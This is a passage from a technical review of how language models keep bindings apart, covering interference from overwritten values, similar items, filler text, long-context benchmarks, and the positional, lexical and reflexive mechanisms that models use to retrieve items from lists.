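Measuring recall at more loads doesn't show whether a model loses values or keeps them all but often can't retrieve them, because both could produce identical recall curves.

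Someone has to supply a value again if it is gone, but if it is still present, changing the model's activations might be enough to recover it.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used probes to look for values of the second kind. They gave models eight bindings and a short filler, then probed the residual stream at the end of the question, only on trials the model had answered wrongly. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the probe identified the right obligation about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random from the list. Results ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B. Gong likewise found that, in a letter-matching task, probes could often read the information needed for a correct decision on trials that models got wrong.

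But a model does not always use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Bogdan and Lindsey found that while Qwen3-32B processed text about one character, its activations also contained the previous character's trait. When asked directly who had the trait, the model used the original description rather than this second copy.

Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore tested whether the information they had found could change the answer, using six bindings and 256 tokens of filler. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the residual stream away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer to choose the direction. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32% to 75%. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors, so at least some of the missing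 answers must have been present in a form that could still affect the output.

On most wrong trials, the probe didn't find the right answer either, so these results don't show that most errors are failures of access. The model might have lost those values, or kept them in a form or at a token that the probe could not read. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the intervention raised accuracy by only 4 points, and even pushing directly towards the correct answer repaired just 18% of the errors.

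## What happens when the competing items resemble each other?

The difficulty of a list depends on how similar its items are, as well as how many there are. The attributes can be close in meaning, as when Pete loves apple pie and Tim loves cherry pie. The entities can share features, as when a list includes both Pete Smith and Pete Jones, or an image contains a red square and a red circle. A text can also give one entity successive attributes, so that Pete first loves pie, then jam and finally tea, and only the last is still true. Researchers usually call such an entity a *key* and its successive attributes *values*.

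Most of the evidence from text concerns repeated keys. The evidence on shared features comes mostly from images, and few text experiments vary the similarity of names or attributes while keeping the load fixed.

### One key with many values

Wang and Sun modelled their test on records such as a patient's blood pressure, which might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. They used 46 keys, each the name of a category such as "landform", and gave every key between 3 and 400 values from its own category, such as "valley" and "dune". The updates to different keys came in random order, and the model then had to give the last value of each key. With 400 updates per key, the input holds 18,400 key-value pairs, 46 of which are current.

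Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, as it did with the number of keys. A model that fell this way from 100% at 3 updates to zero at 400 would lose about 14 percentage points with each doubling, whether from 3 to 6 or from 200 to 400. The largest models kept relatively high accuracy at 400 updates, while all but one of the medium-sized models dropped to zero.

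The wrong answers also changed as updates accumulated. With few updates, they were mostly values the key had held shortly before its final value. With more, the models returned much older values, along with a few that had never appeared in the input. At the highest numbers of updates, these invented values became common, although many wrong answers were still values from the first few updates.

To test longer values, Wang and Sun joined several words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana", and gave each key 20 updates. Accuracy fell below 40% in every model when values grew from one word to ten, and it was close to zero in most models at forty words. They conclude that extra updates, extra keys and longer values all use up a single limited capacity. The result for long values supports this only weakly, because longer values are also harder to copy. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each word right,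 independently of the others, it would reproduce all ten only 35% of the time, even with no increase in interference.

Telling models to forget a key's earlier values raised accuracy at 100 updates by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a made-up question and answer about the earlier updates, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it.

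In this test, all the values of a key belong to one category, so they are similar in meaning. The test therefore can't separate the effect of repeating a key from the effect of similar values. The categories also make different keys harder to mix up, since a model asked for a landform can rule out "hammer" without using any binding.

### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models streams containing 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values in each, and asked for either the first or the last value in a category from the same streams. Average accuracy on first values was 94% with 3 values per category and 96% with 50, then fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on last values fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Every model did better on first values than on last ones on a summary score covering all the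 stream lengths. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new pairs disrupt their memory of old pairs more than old pairs disrupt their memory of new ones.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the order of processing protects early values, since an early token can influence almost all of the text and a late one very little of it. They did not look inside the models to check this, and the layout of their streams could be a simpler explanation. Each stream opens with the first values of all 46 categories and then mixes the updates, so a model can find all the first values in one block but has to find the last values among updates to other categories.

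The size of the gap also varies widely across models. Out of a possible 188 points, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. The transformer design therefore doesn't make a large gap unavoidable. Some individual results look odd, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's score. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on first values was 0% with 3 values per category and 76% with 300.

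Chattaraj and Raj also sorted the cases where models failed to give the last value. In 56% of them the model gave another value from the right category, in 43% it gave no value, and in only 0.2% it gave a value that had never appeared in the stream. This conflicts with Wang and Sun, who describe a final stage in which values from outside the stream become common. The two studies used very similar streams, so the difference may come from the choice of models or from how each group classified unclear answers.

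Findings also differ on which old values models return. Chattaraj and Raj found that, with three values per category, wrong answers to last-value questions came mostly from early in the stream. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found the opposite in a test that repeatedly reassigned one variable among unrelated lines. When there were two old values, all 54 of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors were the more recent one. With eight old values, 44% were the most recent, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and none were the first.

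The number of keys can't fully explain this disagreement. Wang and Sun used 46 keys, as Chattaraj and Raj did, and still found that errors at low loads came from positions just before the last value. The evidence that old values are the main competitors is clearer. Of the 333 errors that Qwen2.5-7B made in the test by Guo and colleagues, 331 were old values of the variable in the question.

### How an overwritten value differs from an ordinary binding

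In static lists like those of Ravulapalli and Chadha, where attributes never change, the name in the question matches only one entry, so finding that entry is enough to answer it. But if a text gives Pete nine foods in turn and the question asks for the latest, all nine match his name. The first eight are lures, which match the question in content but appear at the wrong place in the text. A model that ignored order would pick the latest food only one time in nine.

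Guo and colleagues tested this difference with inputs of equal length. Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o answered every question correctly when a 320-line input gave the variable only one value, but all three made errors when the same number of lines included 64 old values. High accuracy on a static list is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfect on Zahn and Chana's 7,000 unchanging drug facts, but it scored about two thirds of the possible points on Chattaraj and Raj's last-value questions.

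A simplified one-layer transformer shows how old values can add up. Suppose that the attention score of the current value is higher than that of each old value by Δ, and that there are k old values. Of the attention that goes to this variable, softmax gives the current value a share of

1 / (1 + k × e^(−Δ)).

If Δ is 4, the current value gets 98% of the attention when there is one old value, 85% when there are ten, 50% when there are 55 and 12% when there are 399. Each old value gets much less attention than the current one, but together they can get more. Guo and colleagues assume that the model copies a value with a probability equal to its share of attention, in which case these percentages are also the model's accuracy.

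This formula has the same form as the recall curve for ordinary lists, with a slope of 1 and a midpoint at e^Δ old values. Its middle section is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, much like the decline Wang and Sun measured. But the formula treats all old values as equally strong, and the errors in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that recent ones are stronger.

A model that returns an old value can still contain the current one internally. Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer to identify the current value from 21 candidates. On trials where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B returned old values, the probe gave the current value an average probability of more than 80%. In a control with shuffled labels, the average was 3% to 6%.

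Repeating an old value can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the text says that the value is out of date. In one conversation, a user says that visual learning works best, later prefers reading, and near the end remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer applies. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual", while GPT-4o answered "reading". In a larger set of conversations, Guo and colleagues moved a similar remark closer to the question without changing its wording. Qwen's rate of old-value errors rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o made no such errors in either position.

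Newer models handle simple overwriting much better. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even after reasoning briefly, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Wang and Sun's experiments ended in May 2025. In most of their comparisons, models that reasoned before answering did no better than standard ones.

More complicated updates still cause errors. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a slot currently held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, but a length limit cut off nine of its responses. Both models were always correct when the input stated the final contents directly. Each move's result depends on earlier moves, so the errors could come from working through a long chain of changes as well as from interference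 by old values.

### Images in which objects share features

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* tested whether shared features cause binding errors in models that process images. It used four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three tasks that draw on research into human vision.

In the search task, half the images contained a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, whether there were 4 distractors or 50. In the harder version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so every distractor shared the target's colour or shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

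So the number of objects alone can't explain the errors. But the easy version required no binding, because the prompt asked only whether the image contained any green shapes. The comparison shows that models had trouble when they had to combine colour and shape, but it doesn't measure how much worse they get as objects become more alike.

The counting task used images of 1 to 20 objects. The models were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. A model cannot mix up the colours of objects that are all the same colour, so this result points to interference between similar objects in general rather than binding errors.

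The scene-description task came closest to measuring the risk of a binding error. The researchers counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, which could lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The scenes contained 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid objects. Models made more errors in scenes with more objects and in scenes with more triplets, and they made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets.

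The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes appeared, so scenes with many triplets were more repetitive. Some of the extra errors could therefore come from general similarity. The models were also proprietary, so the researchers could not examine their internals.

In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that seven open vision-language models tag each object with a position ID, which works like a binding ID but records where the object is. When a prompt mentions a red square, the model retrieves the square's position ID, which it can then use to work out which object to describe next. The models represented these IDs less accurately when objects in an image shared features, both when retrieving the ID of an object in the prompt and when selecting the ID of the next object to describe. Assouel and colleagues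 trace the models' binding errors to this loss of accuracy.

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B during a search task in which some distractors shared a feature with the target and others shared none. Most of the attention to distractors went to those that shared a feature. The model also represented objects with one feature in common as partly similar, as we would expect if it builds each object from reusable codes for colour and shape.

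These studies support the idea that shared features cause interference, but they tested models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also found that search was imperfect in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL, and that it improved when the researchers added visual structure to the images. In scenes of solid objects, this raised Claude's score from 0.80 to 0.86. None of these experiments measured how often the newest models make such errors.

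### Similar names and attributes in text

Similar entities cause trouble in practical text tasks too. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that chose the right tool for sending an email but sent it to the wrong Alex. None of the models chose the wrong tool in the test, so the errors were in choosing which person, document or event to act on. But some of the requests were ambiguous, and the test did not hold the number of candidates fixed while varying how similar they were.

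Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran one of the few tests that varied the similarity of competing items. They gave models four keys at a time, each four words long, with zero to three words in common. They compared two ways of encoding word order in a transformer. The usual design supplies position information in every layer, while a newer one supplies it only in layers that attend to nearby text. The newer design was better at retrieving several targets from a long input but worse at telling similar keys apart.

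Their explanation is that the newer design relies less on an item's place in the list and more on its content. In small models that differed only in this part of the design, the share of answers that followed list order was 18% with the older design and 10% with the newer one. When several keys contain the same words, their content is a less reliable guide to the answer, but their places in the list remain distinct. How much harm similar names do therefore seems to depend on which signals a model uses to find the answer.

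*TANSAR* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. It describes an artificial memory that stores pairs by adding them together in a single matrix, so looking up one key also retrieves parts of the answers for similar keys. With unrelated keys, this crosstalk reached a set level after 257 pairs. When the keys were grouped into 64 topics, with similar keys within each topic, it reached the same level after only 58. The average similarity across all the keys was low, so a few close neighbours can matter much more than the average suggests. A transformer keeps its tokens separate and does not have to combine pairs like this, so the figures don't carry over directly to language models.

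There is even less evidence on similar attributes. Tests of repeated keys use values from one category but don't compare them with unrelated values. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not vary how similar the tasks in their lists are. A direct test could assign eight foods to eight people and vary only how alike the foods are, then vary only how alike the names are. If similar foods caused errors, a model that should answer "apple pie" would answer "cherry pie" more often than "soup". The test would also need to use words of the same length and frequency, since both could affect recall.

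### How people's errors compare

Binding errors are also common in human memory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed people two to eight words in a row of frames, then pointed to one frame and asked which word had been there. The answer options included other words from the list and words not on it.

As lists grew longer, the main change was that people made more binding errors, which means they chose a different word from the same list. In one experiment, which drew its words from a pool of 1,198, they hardly ever chose a word from outside the list. A second experiment reused the same 16 words from trial to trial, which made it harder to remember which ones had been in the current list. The table shows the second experiment's results when the options included every word from the list and four others.

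| Words in the list | Correct | Another word from the list | A word not in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 4% | about 0% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| 8 | 62% | 29% | 9% |

Oberauer fitted two statistical models that estimate memory for words separately from memory for their places. In both models, memory for places clearly declined as lists grew longer, while memory for the words showed no clear decline. He concluded that working memory capacity limits bindings rather than items.

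Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, accepts the limit on bindings but argues that the second experiment shows a limit on items too. With eight words in the list, seven of the eleven wrong options came from the list, so people guessing at random would pick a list word in 64% of their errors. The actual figure was 76%, only moderately higher. On trials with just one word from the list and one new word, Cowan estimates that people remembered nearly all the words in lists of four, but only 5.2 out of six and 6.4 out of eight.

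Like people, language models often give wrong answers that come from the input, as their errors on overwritten values show. But each position in Oberauer's lists had one word that never changed, so the lists are closer to static binding than to repeated updates. The first experiment is also the better comparison for a model that receives a single list, because its input contains no earlier lists that could supply wrong answers.

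Comparing people with models on this task would also require controlling which wrong answers are available. People confuse nearby words in a list more often than distant ones, so Oberauer chose options from the list by how close they were to the right answer. If he had chosen them at random, the options in longer lists would have been more distant on average, making those lists seem easier than they were.

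## Do long inputs and shuffled order do damage of their own?

Lists with more bindings also contain more text, so length could explain some of the drop in recall. Experiments that vary the two separately show that unrelated text can sharply lower recall in small models even when the number of bindings stays the same. Shuffling the order can also cause errors, including in much larger models. The newest frontier models handle long inputs far better, at least when they only have to tell a few similar items apart.

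### Load and length grow together

The list of Ann, Joe, Pete, Tim and their foods is 12 words long. A list of 40 people in the same style would be 120 words long, and its average item would be about 60 words from the question instead of 6. If a model does worse on the longer list, the cause could be the extra bindings, the extra text or the extra distance.

Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a cleaner comparison, which would vary the number of distinct bindings while keeping the total number of tokens and the position of the queried entity the same. In this example, the short list would need 108 words of padding with no bindings, and Pete would have to appear at the same point in both texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran length-matched and padded versions of their task, mainly to study position confusion.

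### Filler lowers recall even for a single binding

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the effect of length at a fixed load of eight bindings. They put increasing amounts of unrelated text between the list and the question for eight models. Without filler, the models' recall ranged from 0.27 to 0.96. With 256 tokens of filler, less than a page, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, with a median of 0.20. Picking a word from the list at random would score 0.125, so some of these models had almost no measurable binding left.

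The models that did best without filler were not protected, and the speed of the decline did not follow the models' ranking by capacity.

Filler also caused errors when the input held only one binding. These can't be binding errors, because there was no other binding to confuse with the right one. In the 12 models with full recall curves, 256 tokens of filler removed a median of 0.137 of the single-binding ceiling. The loss was only 0.016 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 0.538 in Pythia-410M. Models with more capacity tended to lose less, but the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

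Because the filler came after the list, it increased both the length of the input and the distance from each binding to the question. Putting the same filler before the list would add length but not distance, so comparing the two placements could show whether length or distance matters more.

### A fall in capacity can be a fall in basic reliability

K50 depends on the single-binding ceiling, so when filler lowers that ceiling, researchers have to decide whether to use the ceiling measured without filler or the one measured with it.

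Let p_D(K) be recall at load K with D tokens of filler, C_D the single-binding ceiling with that filler, C_0 the ceiling without it, and b the chance level. Measured against the new ceiling, retained recall is

r_D(K) = (p_D(K) − b) / (C_D − b).

Measured against the old ceiling, it is

R_D(K) = (p_D(K) − b) / (C_0 − b).

The share of above-chance recall that survives the filler when there is only one binding is

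g_D = (C_D − b) / (C_0 − b).

Multiplying r_D(K) by g_D cancels the term C_D − b, which gives Ravulapalli and Chadha's identity:

R_D(K) = g_D × r_D(K).

Filler can therefore lower retained recall as measured against the old ceiling without changing how recall depends on load.

The model in the earlier example has a K50 of 8, a slope of 1.2 and a ceiling of 0.95. If filler lowers the ceiling to 0.60 without changing the curve r(K), and chance is 0.04, then g is 0.56/0.91, or about 0.615.

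| Bindings (K) | Correct without filler | Correct with filler | Retained recall, new ceiling | Retained recall, old ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 51% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 67% | 43% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 50% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 32% | 21% | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Against the new ceiling, the midpoint is still 8. Against the old one, the model reaches the midpoint when 0.615 × r(K) = 0.5, which means r(K) = 0.8125. Solving the curve for K gives

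K = 8 × (0.1875 / 0.8125)^(1/1.2) ≈ 2.4.

Both figures describe the same answers. In this example, filler has removed the same proportion of the model's above-chance recall at every load, including a load of one, so giving the model better ways to separate bindings would not repair the loss. Reporting that filler cut the model's capacity from 8 to 2.4 would misleadingly suggest that the model can no longer keep as many bindings apart.

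If g is below one half, the model falls below the old halfway point with just one binding, so K50 has no meaningful value on that scale. This happened with Pythia-410M.

The choice of ceiling also made a large difference in the real data. Against the old ceiling, the median model kept only 53.5% of its K50 after 256 tokens of filler, and K50 fell in 10 of 11 models. Against the new ceilings, the median model kept 96.3%, and K50 fell in 5 of 9 models. The slopes didn't change consistently. So in a typical model, the filler seems to have lowered the ceiling and left the rest of the curve roughly unchanged.

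The test with eight bindings fits poorly with the idea that filler only lowers the ceiling. If that were its only effect, a median loss of 0.137 would take a model from 54% correct at eight bindings to a little under half, but the actual median was 20%. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of models, but it suggests that filler harms lists more than single bindings in at least some models. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose checking this directly by using each model's curve without filler and its new ceiling to predict its recall with filler at every load, but they have not reported results.

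### Asking for more answers from the same text

Wang and Sun tried to separate interference from length by keeping the text the same size. Their stream always contained 46 keys, each updated either 125 or 350 times, for a total of 5,750 or 16,100 key-value pairs. They varied only how many keys the model had to report, from 1 to 46. They named those keys both before and after the stream.

Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of requested keys doubled. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked to report two keys but scored below 5% when asked to report all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that the requested keys compete for a limited capacity separate from the size of the input window.

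The length of the input and the number of bindings in it both stayed the same, so neither can explain this decline. But the required answer grew from one value to 46, and early mistakes in a long answer could lead to later ones. Asking for each key in a separate prompt would remove this problem.

A second version of the test makes the length of the answer look even more important. Wang and Sun varied the number of keys in the stream and asked for all of them. With two keys and 125 updates each, the stream has only 250 pairs. The fixed-length version mixed the two requested keys with 44 others in a stream of 5,750 pairs, but the extra 5,500 pairs made little difference to accuracy.

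This also weakens the argument that more keys lower accuracy by giving the model more bindings to keep apart. When the stream grew, the answer also got longer, and accuracy fell nearly as much in the fixed-length test, which added no keys to the text.

Extra text had little effect in Wang and Sun's experiments, but 256 tokens of filler did damage in Ravulapalli and Chadha's. Wang and Sun tested many much larger models, and each of their keys had its own category of values, which made the keys hard to mix up. Either difference could explain this. Across 30 open models, the size of the input window had no significant effect on resistance to old values once Wang and Sun accounted for model size.

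### Regular and shuffled order

The order of the updates also affects accuracy. As the number of updates grew in Wang and Sun's tests, accuracy declined gradually if the updates were shuffled but dropped suddenly if they were strictly sequential. The number of updates needed to cause the drop varied between models and was higher for larger models of the same family. Below that number, shuffled updates caused errors that sequential ones did not, so the number of updates can't be the only cause.

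Shuffling may make the current values harder to find. If a stream goes through 46 keys in a fixed rotation, the last 46 pairs contain all the current values. In a long random stream, someone reading backwards from the end would need to go through an average of about

46 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/46) ≈ 203 pairs

before seeing every key at least once. That stretch would contain 46 current values and about 157 outdated ones. Wang and Sun always asked for the latest value because they wanted to keep the search easy, but it is considerably harder in a shuffled stream than in an orderly one.

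Wang and Sun interpret the sudden drop in the ordered version as a hard capacity limit, but it could also reflect how similar the keys' situations are. In a regular sequence, a model that fails on one key will probably fail on the others at about the same point, so average accuracy would drop all at once. In a shuffled stream, some current values are much further back than others. If the model failed on different keys at different points, average accuracy would decline gradually, even if each key had its own sharp threshold. Wang and Sun did not test this possibility.

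Reversing a text seems to matter less than shuffling it. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, gave models a log of orders to buy and sell shares, some of them later cancelled, and asked how a new order would trade. Listing the log from newest to oldest usually changed scores by less than 3 points in the models they compared. A reversed log is still in a regular order, so this result doesn't contradict Wang and Sun's. The task requires calculation as well as recall, and many models did little better than a simple guessing rule, so their scores had little room to fall.

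### Long inputs with several similar targets

The position of an item in a long text can affect recall even when nothing else in the text resembles it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Many newer models can look up a single item almost perfectly in very long texts, so researchers have turned to tests with several similar targets.

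The most common test is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem about a particular animal, and gets a different reply each time. The model then has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the third, without confusing it with the others.

Length matters in this test. Yen and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B four similar targets in inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its score fell from 91% to 63%, and most of the drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. On simple lookup tests, the same model scored at least 99% at every length. Kimi Linear's score with four similar targets fell less, from 94% to 82%. However, the extra text in MRCR consists of more requests and replies, some of which partly resemble the targets, rather than neutral filler.

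*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with eight similar targets and averaged their scores over a range of lengths, giving more weight to longer inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 50% on inputs of up to a million, which implies an average of about 45% beyond 128,000. GPT-5.2 dropped from 88% to 47%, but its input window was too short for the longest inputs. Huang and colleagues removed the middle of any text that didn't fit, which may have deleted some targets.

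Long inputs harmed some abilities more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% across lengths of up to a million tokens on a task that involved classifying new examples after reading many labelled ones. A model can learn the same category from several examples, so missing one of them matters little, whereas in MRCR only one reply is correct.

Scores can also fall as the number of targets grows, even when length stays about the same. *LongForge* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the best of the existing sets of long documents, scored 27% with two targets, 19% with four and 12% with eight on inputs in the 256,000-token range. A model that found all the matching replies and picked one at random would score roughly 50%, 25% and 12.5%, so the fall doesn't show that extra targets made each reply harder to find.

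Frontier models improved quickly on this test during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, with eight targets and inputs close to a million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On inputs half that long, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The programmer Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

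An MRCR input can run to a million tokens but contain only eight similar targets. In Guo and colleagues' test with 256 old values, the model had to pick out the current value from among them in a much shorter text. High MRCR scores are good evidence that length alone need not make a model fail, but they don't show how many similar items it can handle.

Success on MRCR also doesn't mean that a model can use everything in a long text. Yen and colleagues gave five frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, inputs of 512,000 tokens that described repeated swaps of cups with balls under them. The models were close to perfect on simple lookup at this length, but often located the balls no better than a simple guessing rule. Longer inputs contain more swaps, each of which the model has to apply correctly, so the task confounds length with the amount of work, much as a longer list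 confounds length with load.

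## Do models confuse the positions of entities?

Language models can confuse the positions of entities, especially in the middle of a long list, but they usually still answer correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models have two other ways to find an item, which can compensate for an imprecise signal about its position. There is less evidence that position confusion causes the errors models make on ordinary questions.

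Earlier researchers had explained binding mainly by position, using evidence such as the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found. This account worked well for lists of two or three groups and less well for seven. A *group* is a set of items that the text links, such as Pete and pie, or a musician, a genre and an instrument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the account on lists of up to 20 groups.

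### Three ways to find an item

Suppose the list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. A model could get to "tea" in three ways.

The *positional mechanism* locates Tim in the fourth group and retrieves the food from that group. The *lexical mechanism* retrieves the food that belongs to "Tim", wherever his group is in the list. With the *reflexive mechanism*, the model already has a pointer to the token "tea" and follows it to retrieve the word. The pointer is called reflexive because it originates at the token it points to.

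All three lead to tea, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers used the rearranged list from the earlier example of an interchange intervention:

*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

They copied the residual stream at the last token of this run into the run on the first list. The table shows which answer each mechanism would then produce.

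| Mechanism the model relies on | What the copied vector indicates | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

In the full experiments, each of the three signals could point to any group in the list, so the researchers could measure how each signal's influence depended on where it pointed.

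They also had to copy the vector at the right layer. If they copied it too late, it would already contain the word "pie", and the model would answer "pie" whichever mechanism had found it. For each model, they chose the last layer at which copying the vector did not carry over the second run's answer. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the last token held the information needed to find the answer.

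### Why a model would point to a word before retrieving it

The reflexive mechanism seems unnecessary for the question about Tim. It makes more sense for "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" can't contain a food that comes later in the text.

But information can move forward. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model creates a pointer to "Tim" at that token, and attention copies the pointer forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token. From there, the model follows the pointer back to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

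They tested this by blocking attention between particular tokens. On questions like "Who loves tea?", they stopped the queried word ("tea") from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token just after that occurrence. Accuracy fell to 6%. On questions in which the answer comes second, such as which box the medicine is in, they blocked the queried word's attention to every item in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical signal can therefore come directly from the word in the question, but the model has to fetch the reflexive pointer from the list.

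In Gemma 2 2B, the reflexive signal at the list's tokens affected the answer in layers 6 to 12, and the other two signals did so in layers 12 to 19. This order also fits the idea that the model needs an extra step to fetch the reflexive signal.

The four-person example can't show whether the copied vector held a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second input to cod, which does not appear in the first. A pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the first list, but if the vector already held the word, the model should output it. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the layer they had been using, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The second result also shows that the model was not just avoiding foods missing from its list.

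### The positional signal is weakest in the middle

When the positional signal pointed to the first or last group in a list of 20, all nine models (2 to 72 billion parameters) almost always gave the item from that group, even though the other two signals pointed elsewhere. When it pointed to the middle of the list, they followed it only about 20% of the time, which is still more than the 5% expected from picking a group at random.

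The lexical and reflexive signals accounted for many of the other answers, and word order determined which of the two mattered more. When the answer was the first item in a group, such as Mary in "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", the models relied on the reflexive signal, because the words in the question came after the answer in the list. When the answer was the last item, such as the guitar, they relied mainly on the lexical signal. For a middle item, such as pop, they used both.

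Some answers matched none of the three signals. Most of these came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, as we would expect if the model confused positions. For example, if the signal indicated group 10, the model would be more likely to choose from group 9 or 11 than from group 5 or 15.

In tests of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with every number of groups from 3 to 20, the positional signal remained effective at both ends of the list but gradually lost influence in the middle as the list grew. Varying the phrasing from group to group made no difference. Within the Qwen family, the positional signal was more effective in larger models.

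Probes trained to identify a group's place in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups gave similar results. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart from the others, while the middle ones overlapped considerably. The places also became harder to distinguish as the number of groups increased.

The first and last groups have one neighbour to be confused with instead of two, so models would do better on them even if the signal were equally blurred everywhere. This can't explain the whole pattern, because with uniform blur, a model that was wrong 80% of the time in the middle would still be wrong about 40% of the time at the ends.

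The strong signal at the end of the list is harder to reconcile with Zhou's finding that the last addresses in a list are the closest together, which should make them the easiest to confuse. The results may differ because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied full activations, which contain some useful information that Zhou's averaged addresses lack.

Independent evidence indicates that position and wording act as separate signals. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from the earlier one. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) identified which parts of these vectors match when two tokens share a place in the list, and which match when they involve the same item. They studied nine attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using lists that placed nine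 objects in lettered boxes.

The part that encoded order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the part that encoded the item's identity took up nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues swapped either part of the right box's key with the same part of another box's key, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping both parts moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

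The number of dimensions did not seem to depend on how many objects were in the list. If that holds for longer lists, a model would have to fit more positions into the same two or three dimensions, which could be why neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide weaker support in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave CodeLlama-13B texts that described the contents of seven boxes and then added more objects. Copying positional information from one run into another redirected the model more reliably to objects added near the end than to objects in the opening description. This is consistent with the positional signal being stronger near the end of the input. But the model also used partly different attention heads for the description and the additions, so position may not be the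 only reason for the difference.

### How the three signals combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that gives each group a score. Let i be a group's place in the list, and let p, l and r be the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The score of group i is

Y(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)) + w_lex(l) × 1{i = l} + w_ref(r) × 1{i = r}.

N is the bell-shaped normal curve, centred on p with a standard deviation (width) of σ(p). The expression 1{i = l} equals 1 when i is l and 0 otherwise, so the lexical term raises the score of only one group. The reflexive term works the same way. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

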